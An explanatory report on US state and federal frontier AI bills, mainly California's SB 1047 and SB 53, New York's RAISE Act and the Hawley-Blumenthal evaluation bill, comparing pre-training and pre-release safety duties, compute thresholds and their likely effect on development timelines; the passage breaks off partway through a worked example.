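# Safety Requirements Before Training and Before Release in Frontier AI Bills, and Their Effect on Development Timelines

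## What is a frontier AI bill, and at which points in a model's life can it impose duties?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law regulating developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most such bills address a narrow class of severe harm, which many of them call catastrophic risk. California's 2025 law, SB 53, is typical. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

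The bills otherwise differ a great deal. Some require only that a developer publish certain information by the day it releases a model. Others impose duties that a developer must meet before it starts training, or forbid release until a government body approves it. How much a duty can delay a model depends largely on when in the model's life it applies and who decides whether the developer has met it.

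### The stages of a model's life

The developer of a frontier model first decides on the model's size and the quantity of data, and sets aside the computing power. Training start is the moment the main training run begins. During this run, which engineers call "pre-training" because more training follows it, the developer's computers feed the model trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer turns the raw model into a usable assistant by fine-tuning it on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

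The term "pre-training" can mislead a reader of bills, because pre-training is part of training. A duty that falls due "before training" must therefore be met before pre-training starts, while the model is still a plan. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill better known as SB 1047, required developers to meet its first duties "before beginning to initially train" a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, likewise date the beginning of a model's life to the start of the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came earlier. Before that run there is no model to test, so a check can examine only the developer's security, its plans and its means of stopping the run.

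Once a model exists, staff and outside evaluators can properly test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The developer may already be using the model for its own programming and research, which can begin well before release. SB 1047 put any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance under the same conditions as release. SB 53 is milder. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

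Next, some outsiders may get limited access. Under SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a firm hired to attack the model can work on it before any release duty applies. Giving an early customer access for its own business does count as release. General release follows, by subscription, through a programming interface for other companies' software, or by publication of the weights (the trained parameters). A developer can switch off a subscription or an interface but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

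Duties can continue after release, because developers keep changing their models. The Commission treats everything the same provider later does to a model as part of the same lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version". The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a similar phrase for any significant change in how a developer offers the model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary.

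### Which models count

For a duty to apply before training, developers must be able to tell before they start whether a model is covered. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators use the number of computing operations, roughly the additions and multiplications, that go into training it. Most US bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale danger.

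For a large language model the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

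Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 17 × 10^12, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the American threshold of 10^26. With 16 trillion tokens it would take 9.6 × 10^25, just under. The guidelines also allow a hardware-based count, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the 17-trillion-token run would take about 24 days, assuming the Commission's example figures of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation.

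The approximation holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula overstates their total compute if P includes all of them. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in estimates, far more than the 2 per cent by which the model in the example exceeds the threshold. The American definitions also count post-training compute. A developer could start a run believing the model would stay below 10^26 and cross the threshold months later during reinforcement learning, too late to meet any duty that applies before training. To address this, the Commission has developers estimate the total compute before the run, notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring the count.

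Computing power is also a rough guide to danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of SB 1047, noted that the leading models of the day used about a tenth of the bill's threshold. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of grave harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless. This uncertainty is why bills include clauses that let an agency change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows the responsible official only to raise it, even though the official must take account of advances in efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because better training methods let a later model do the same damage with less computing.

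Many bills also set a cost or revenue threshold, chiefly to spare small companies. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing for it cost more than $100 million at market prices, so coverage depended on the rental price of chips. The example run takes about 57 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered it at $2 an hour (about $115 million) but not at $1.50 (about $86 million). SB 53 instead places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

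Revenue is also an imperfect measure, because a laboratory can spend billions of investors' money while selling little. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts spending too. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory with no sales would fall outside the upper tiers however much it spent.

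### What the duties demand, from weakest to strongest

The table orders the main kinds of duty by how far release depends on the judgment of someone other than the developer.

| Duty | Who judges the risk | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | The developer | No |
| Follow the plan | The developer, by its own criteria | Only if the plan requires it |
| Report incidents | The developer, then the agency that receives the report | No |
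| Undergo an audit | An outside auditor | Usually not |
| Meet a standard of care | The developer first, a court afterwards | Until the developer has made its own assessment and put safeguards in place |
| Submit to government testing | Government evaluators | For the test, and for its result if the government can block release |
| Obtain approval | A regulator | Yes, until the regulator agrees |

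The plan is the developer's safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes their commitments legally binding. A company that promised a month of outside testing before each release would have to wait that month before releasing its model, while a company with a vaguer framework would not. This gives developers a reason to promise little. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by setting federal minimum requirements for frameworks.

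Publishing a plan and reporting incidents are disclosure duties. They require a developer to give information to the public or an agency, but release does not depend on how anyone judges that information. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The model may already have been in use for months when the developer reports the incident.

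Audits differ in scope and timing. An auditor may check only whether the developer followed its own framework. An independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the first kind of audit for large developers and both kinds for very large ones. Neither audit has to finish before release, but a verification organisation that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model by emergency order. An audit can also be a release condition, a requirement that the developer must meet before it may lawfully release a model. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly committee analysed in June 2024 would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028.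 The final version replaced this with a yearly audit.

A standard of care works like negligence law. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, its term for catastrophes such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval, and the state's Attorney General could sue if it judged wrongly. The Assembly committee could therefore insist that the bill created no licensing regime, even though it contained a release condition.

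The strictest bills involve the government directly before a model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two such federal proposals. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every release of an advanced model, with verification organisations doing the assessment. If an understaffed regulator fails to act, a developer subject only to a power to block can release on schedule, while one that needs approval has to wait.

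### From SB 1047 to December 2026

California's SB 1047 began on 7 February 2024 and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press' tracker page, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year halt to state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and California's SB 53 became law on 29 September. By October 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, a White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with the government before release. In the same weeks, Representatives Jay Obernolte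 and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care and a power to block models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a set of principles that included a testing role for the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and a revised FRONTIER Act appeared at the start of December, when, as Hashim and colleagues also reported, a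 White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The objection

Critics often say the stricter bills would slow deployment without improving safety. The claim about deployment and the claim about safety need different evidence.

The first is that requirements add delay, meaning that they postpone a release past the date the developer would otherwise have released the model. Time spent on testing that the developer would have done anyway does not count. The second is that requirements add no safety, meaning that the chance of catastrophic harm is the same with or without them. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that early measures based on thin evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", and also the reply that waiting for stronger evidence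 could leave society unprepared.

Either claim could be true while the other is false, and the two are in more tension than the slogan implies. The Assembly committee defended SB 1047 partly by arguing that its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, the assessments would have added little delay, but they would also have done little to improve safety, except at a developer that was not doing what it claimed.

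## What would developers have had to do before starting to train a model?

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the fullest American attempt to set conditions that developers must meet before training a model. Early versions would have required developers to judge how dangerous a model would be before building it. The final text mostly dropped that requirement and instead listed precautions, many of which a developer could take without knowing what the model would be able to do.

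### The early version: a safety judgment in advance

In its version of 8 April 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. That meant the ability to enable any of these harms:

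- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal in a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and account for later modifications, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out the capability.

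The bill let a developer make the determination by comparing the planned model with one already accepted as harmless. The planned model had to be expected to score lower on the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. This would have suited a company some way behind the leaders, but it was little use to one trying to build the most capable model in the world, because that model would be expected to outperform every model available for comparison.

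A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it first secured the model against theft, built a way to shut it down, followed official guidance and industry best practice, and wrote a safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model to see whether it could make the determination after all. This second route also required prediction, because the developer had to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

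The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the scheme a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to test the model to make the determination but could not train the model until it had made the determination. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint in its June analysis and agreed that the bill put developers in an impossible position. The complaint was overstated, because developers who could not make the determination could use the second route. By 5 June the California Legislature had also made the determination optional, renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The clause on refraining from training was more open to the Chamber's criticism, because no developer could show by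 testing the model that it had complied.

The exemption was also weak as a safety measure. A developer that wrongly predicted that its model would be harmless could have trained a dangerous one without any of the bill's security or shutdown measures. If the mistake was made in good faith, the developer only had to report it within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties. By then, someone might already have stolen the weights. The Assembly committee also objected that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether. The committee's amendments removed the exemption.

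| | 8 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the model's dangers before training | Required | Optional | Not required |
| Effect of a favourable judgment | Exempt from most duties | Exempt from most duties | No exemption |
| Separate ban on starting if unreasonable risk remains | Yes, without a determination | Yes, without an exemption | No |
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing |
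| Who receives the protocol | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions |

### The final duties

The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the result was a "derivative" of the original model, whose developer had to take reasonable care over the risks the derivative posed. This was a heavy responsibility, because a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. The Assembly committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth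 as many.

Before training began, the developer had to put in place reasonable protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. These had to account for "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. A compliance team would list every person and system with access to the weights, reduce their number, set up monitoring, hire outsiders to try to break in, and record why the protections matched the risk. Most of this work concerns the company and its data centres, so a developer could finish it well before training and reuse it for the next model. The most likely cause of delay would be a new data centre whose hardware was ready before its security measures were.

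The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the final text, this meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Engineers could build and rehearse the procedure on an earlier model. Open-source developers had feared that earlier wording would require them to build a kill switch into models that other people would download. The Assembly committee narrowed the definition so that the control could be in the hardware that trains or runs the model. A developer renting its chips would have depended partly on the cloud company, which needed its own way to shut down a customer's machines and had to check the customer's identity and purpose. A provider new to these checks could have delayed a training run.

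Writing the safety and security protocol would have taken the most work. It had to set out the developer's protections, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the conditions for a full shutdown and the process for changing the protocol itself, all in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to make compliance a condition of training, so a developer that discovered a breach halfway through a run could have had to pause the run. A company that already had a safety framework would mostly have been adapting it, while one starting from nothing might have needed months. Anthropic (2024) wrote in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent "a number of months" drafting and refining its framework.

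The remaining paperwork was lighter. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish the protocol with any necessary redactions, and send the same version to the Attorney General. Naming the staff could take a day, and lawyers could settle the redactions while engineers prepared the run. The list of pre-training requirements also included an annual review and keeping the protocol for five years after the model's withdrawal, though these can only be read as continuing duties. The last item required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. This was so open-ended that no compliance team could be completely confident of having met it, and a cautious legal department might have delayed a run over it.

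The Attorney General would have received the protocol, but developers would not have needed a reply, or any official's approval, before they started training. They would also have had a strong reason to prepare early, because chips cost money even when idle. At $2 per chip per hour, the 100,000 chips in the previous section's example run cost $4.8 million a day.

The fine for a first violation was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or about $11.5 million for the example run, which is less than two and a half days' rent. Fines applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A court injunction was more likely to hold up training. The Attorney General could seek one for any breach, including a missing or inadequate protocol, before anyone had suffered harm.

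### What a developer can predict before training

Some properties of a large model are fairly predictable. Developers train a series of small models by the same method and measure each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They then fit a curve, commonly of this form:

L(C) ≈ a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss, C is the number of computing operations, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Extending the curve gives a forecast of the large model's loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

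However, loss is an average over a great deal of text, while a regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Loss can improve smoothly while the ability to complete a long task improves abruptly. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 80 per cent, the whole attack succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 12 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent, and to 82 per cent if it is 99 per cent. Tests of small models on the complete attack would show almost nothing until shortly before the attack became practical.

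Evaluators can make better forecasts by measuring each step of a task separately and calculating the combined chance of success. But they have to know the steps, and a more capable model might find a different route. They also have to guess what people will do with the model afterwards, since reinforcement learning, software tools or a skilled user can draw out abilities that the raw model does not show. SB 1047's early standard was especially demanding because it required developers to rule out dangerous capabilities even after such modifications. A forecast can justify extra caution about a planned model, but it is poor evidence that a model more capable than any before it will be safe.

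A shutdown mechanism works the same way whether the model turns out to be dangerous or harmless, so a developer can build one without predicting which. Security requires almost as little prediction, though the bill called for protections "appropriate in light of the risks", so a developer still had to judge roughly how attractive the weights would be to a thief. Testing plans depend much more on prediction. Anthropic objected in July that a developer could not practically specify every test in reproducible detail before a training run lasting several months. The final text partly addressed this objection. It required a testing procedure before training, but moved the requirement to record tests in reproducible detail to before use or release.

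An early print of New York's RAISE Act, a State Senate bill, would have required a company new to frontier training to adopt a protocol and file it with the state before training began, but would have let the company leave out the two parts about testing. Developers could instead test partly trained copies during the run, when there is a model to measure. Neither the April nor the final version of SB 1047 specifically required this.

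### The dispute over enforcement before harm

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the most detailed case against the bill as it stood in July. It offered support only if the Legislature removed most "pre-harm enforcement", the power to penalise a developer for an inadequate protocol when no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that a regulator in a mature industry can enforce practices known to work, but that AI safety practices were still being researched. The company had found its own framework ambiguous in many places when it first applied it to a product launch. It warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them. Anthropic wanted developers to design and publish their own protocols, and the state to punish false statements about them. If a catastrophe followed, courts would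 consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm is large enough, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and so would lose less in a catastrophe than the public would. Other people would bear most of the harm if a developer failed to guard against a risk it did not believe in, although Anthropic thought it an advantage that sceptics could make that choice "at their own peril". The argument that the science is immature is stronger, but it counts more against detailed official standards than against requiring security and a way to shut models down.

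The Legislature accepted some of Anthropic's amendments in August, dropping the Frontier Model Division and restricting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to assess a standard as vague as "reasonable care" and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. But it expected that companies like itself could manage the burden. This is useful evidence about delay because Anthropic would have had to comply. However, Anthropic already had a framework, and a newcomer might have found the work harder.

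Other opponents rejected the bill's basic approach. OpenAI opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would hinder innovation and investment without achieving its goals. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Anthropic, despite its own reservations about the bill, had already answered this point in July: courts do not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. If the developer publishes the weights, its work before release may be its last chance to prevent misuse.

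Academics disagreed about the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that its liability and shutdown provisions would discourage the open-source releases that university researchers depend on. The August text reduced this problem by limiting shutdown to copies the developer controlled, but developers still had a duty of care over derivatives, which was most burdensome for those who published their weights. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied to Li that the bill was a "light touch" first step (Bengio, 2024).

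*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. It pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train a model, and that developers would assess their own risks. Some employees of leading developers also signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

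### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialised model might prove as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

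The point about small models is valid but limited. The final bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold. A dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature amended it. This gap supports covering more models, but it is a poor reason to leave the large ones unregulated.

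Newsom proposed looking at a system's "actual risks" instead. Nobody can measure those before training, so a legislature that refuses to use size and cost has little choice but to wait until the model is built. The setting in which people use a model is also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, since someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend the text. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the veto message made the bill sound more prescriptive than it was, since the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose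 it and follow it.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and industry experts (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Newsom was evidently willing to regulate models by size when developers' duties were mainly to disclose information. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on similar grounds, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

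### Later bills

At least one later bill revived SB 1047's duties before training almost word for word. In January 2025 State Senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) in the Massachusetts Legislature. It would have required developers to have security, a shutdown capability, a protocol and responsible senior staff in place before they began to train. In October a legislative committee replaced these provisions with disclosure duties closely modelled on SB 53. The redraft applied to companies that had "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so its duties could begin during a training run, but it set no conditions for starting one.

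The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a proposed change to a later bill, kept a small part of the older approach. It would require a large developer to name the corporate officer responsible for its safety framework, but would not tie this to the start of training. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed even about the milder approach. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supported the state's AI provisions while they were before a conference committee, and OpenAI objected to them.

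An early print of New York's RAISE Act revived a narrower version of the duty, which applied only to companies that had not yet trained a frontier model. Companies that had already trained one needed a protocol before deploying a frontier model. Without the special rule, a newcomer could have finished its first large training run before the law applied to it. The RAISE Act omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and the National Law Review listed this omission among several apparent responses to criticism of the California bill. The strictest federal proposals of 2026, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act, place their main checks before internal use or release.

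## What would a developer have to show before releasing a model?

Three American bills put conditions on release: the final version of SB 1047, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. Under the two state bills, a developer had to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a court could later find that judgment wrong. The Senate bill would require a developer to take part in a government testing programme, regardless of the results.

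### SB 1047: assess, safeguard, and withhold if the risk is unreasonable

Before using or releasing a finished model, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as possible, that the model's actions, and any harm they caused, could be traced back to the model. The California Legislature also added a ban on using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

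Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count towards a critical harm. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for an advocacy group that backed the bill, gave an example of what would still count, a model that expertly combined obscure virology papers to help someone make and release a biological weapon. The developer's model also had to make a real difference, so the developer was not responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

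The August amendments changed "can" to "will" in the ban, which had applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, according to the successive versions of the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Under the old wording, a dangerous ability might have been enough to keep a model off the market. The new wording made it easier for a developer to argue that the risk was acceptable because of its safeguards or because few people were likely to attempt an attack.

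A developer would not have needed an official's approval to release a model. It would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first use or release and every year after that, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to cover the critical harms the model might cause, the risk that the safety and security protocol would not prevent them, and how the officer had verified compliance. The 30 days ran from the first use outside the permitted exceptions, so a company that used a model internally for two months before selling it would have had to file before the launch. Yearly audits, starting in 2026, would have covered all the developer's duties, including the ban, but a model could have been on sale for most of a year before an auditor looked at it.

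The maximum fine rose from 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation to 30 per cent for later ones, or about $34 million for the example run. Damages after a catastrophe could have been far larger, and the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. A late compliance statement would be unlikely to meet that test, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model might, because nobody could recall them.

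### Did the ban reach internal use?

The bill's requirements for releasing a model also applied to a developer's own use of it, except when the developer was training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. Some summaries give a different impression because the Legislature changed the clause late. The July version barred a developer from using a dangerous model "commercially or publicly". The law firm Foley & Lardner therefore noted that the bill did not mention private use and thought its effect on in-house models was unclear. In August the Legislature extended the restriction to any purpose "not exclusively related to" the three exceptions. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, correctly described the final version as covering use as well as release. But it listed these duties under "pre-deployment" and left out the exceptions, so a quick reader could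 still assume that the duties began when customers got access.

The exceptions covered only the training and evaluation of the model in question, so a company that wanted to use one model to write code for the next would first have had to meet the conditions for release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a report by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. A company working that way would in practice have had to meet the conditions before its programmers started using the new model, perhaps months before release. Testing would have delayed the programmers' use of the model, but it would have delayed the launch only if the company needed the model's help to get the product ready or could not finish the tests by the planned launch date.

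Kwon and Casper also note that, internally, developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. SB 1047 did not clearly forbid this. A developer could have argued that the risk was reasonable because only a few vetted employees had access and the company logged their use. That argument would have been harder to make if thousands of staff had access.

### New York's original RAISE Act

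The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) similarly barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Before deployment, it also had to implement a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, record its tests in enough detail to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The Act did not require an audit or a compliance statement.

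"Deploy" included the developer's own use, with exceptions much like California's. New York also exempted using one model to evaluate other frontier models, which would have helped companies that test new models with existing ones.

Its definition of critical harm was narrower than California's. The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A cyberattack directed by a human hacker did not count, however much the model had helped.

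Another clause made the ban harder to enforce in cases of misuse. When a human attacker caused the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, and the attack was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. Read literally, "probable" would excuse most of the releases the Act was meant to stop, since even a very dangerous model is unlikely to lead to a biological attack in any given year. A court might have read the clause more loosely to avoid that result, but a developer would certainly have argued for the literal reading.

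The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without having to show that anyone was harmed. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed this version and replaced it with one centred on transparency.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: taking part in tests

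The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply any materials the Secretary requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a model without meeting both duties, and breaching either duty or the release ban would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

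The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Government testers would try to break the model's safeguards and give the developer a formal report on the risks they found, and the programme would recommend ways to contain those risks. The developer could release the model regardless of the findings. Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing, which suggests that the sponsors did not mean the bill itself to create a licence.

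Press reports made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" and mentioned fines for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate, describing mandatory testing before a model reached the market. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described a duty to submit product information. MIRI's supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), likewise treated the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment.

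The programme could still become something like an approval requirement, because the bill neither defines "participate" nor sets a deadline for the tests. If the Secretary decided that a developer was not participating until the testers had finished, a slow test could delay a release indefinitely. The ban also has no delayed start date, so a developer ready to release a model in the first weeks after enactment might have no programme to join.

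The fine might not deter a large company. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in nearly $14 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the minimum. But the bill sets no maximum, and a court could impose much more. Unlike the two state bills, it does not mention injunctions.

The ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop internal use. Kwon and Casper conclude that it cannot be enforced against a model that never leaves the company. In principle, the daily fine could be, since it also applies to a developer that refuses to take part. They also raise a more practical objection: the department cannot request materials from a company it does not know about, and a model used only internally may leave no public trace. MIRI also wanted developers to make disclosures before training and before internal use. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce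 Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action.

### One model under all three bills

Suppose a company trains a model in the $115 million run described earlier, which is large enough for all three bills to apply. The company asks 100 biology students to each plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half use only the internet, and the other half also use the model. Experts judge 6 of the 50 internet-only plans workable, compared with 15 of the 50 plans made with the model.

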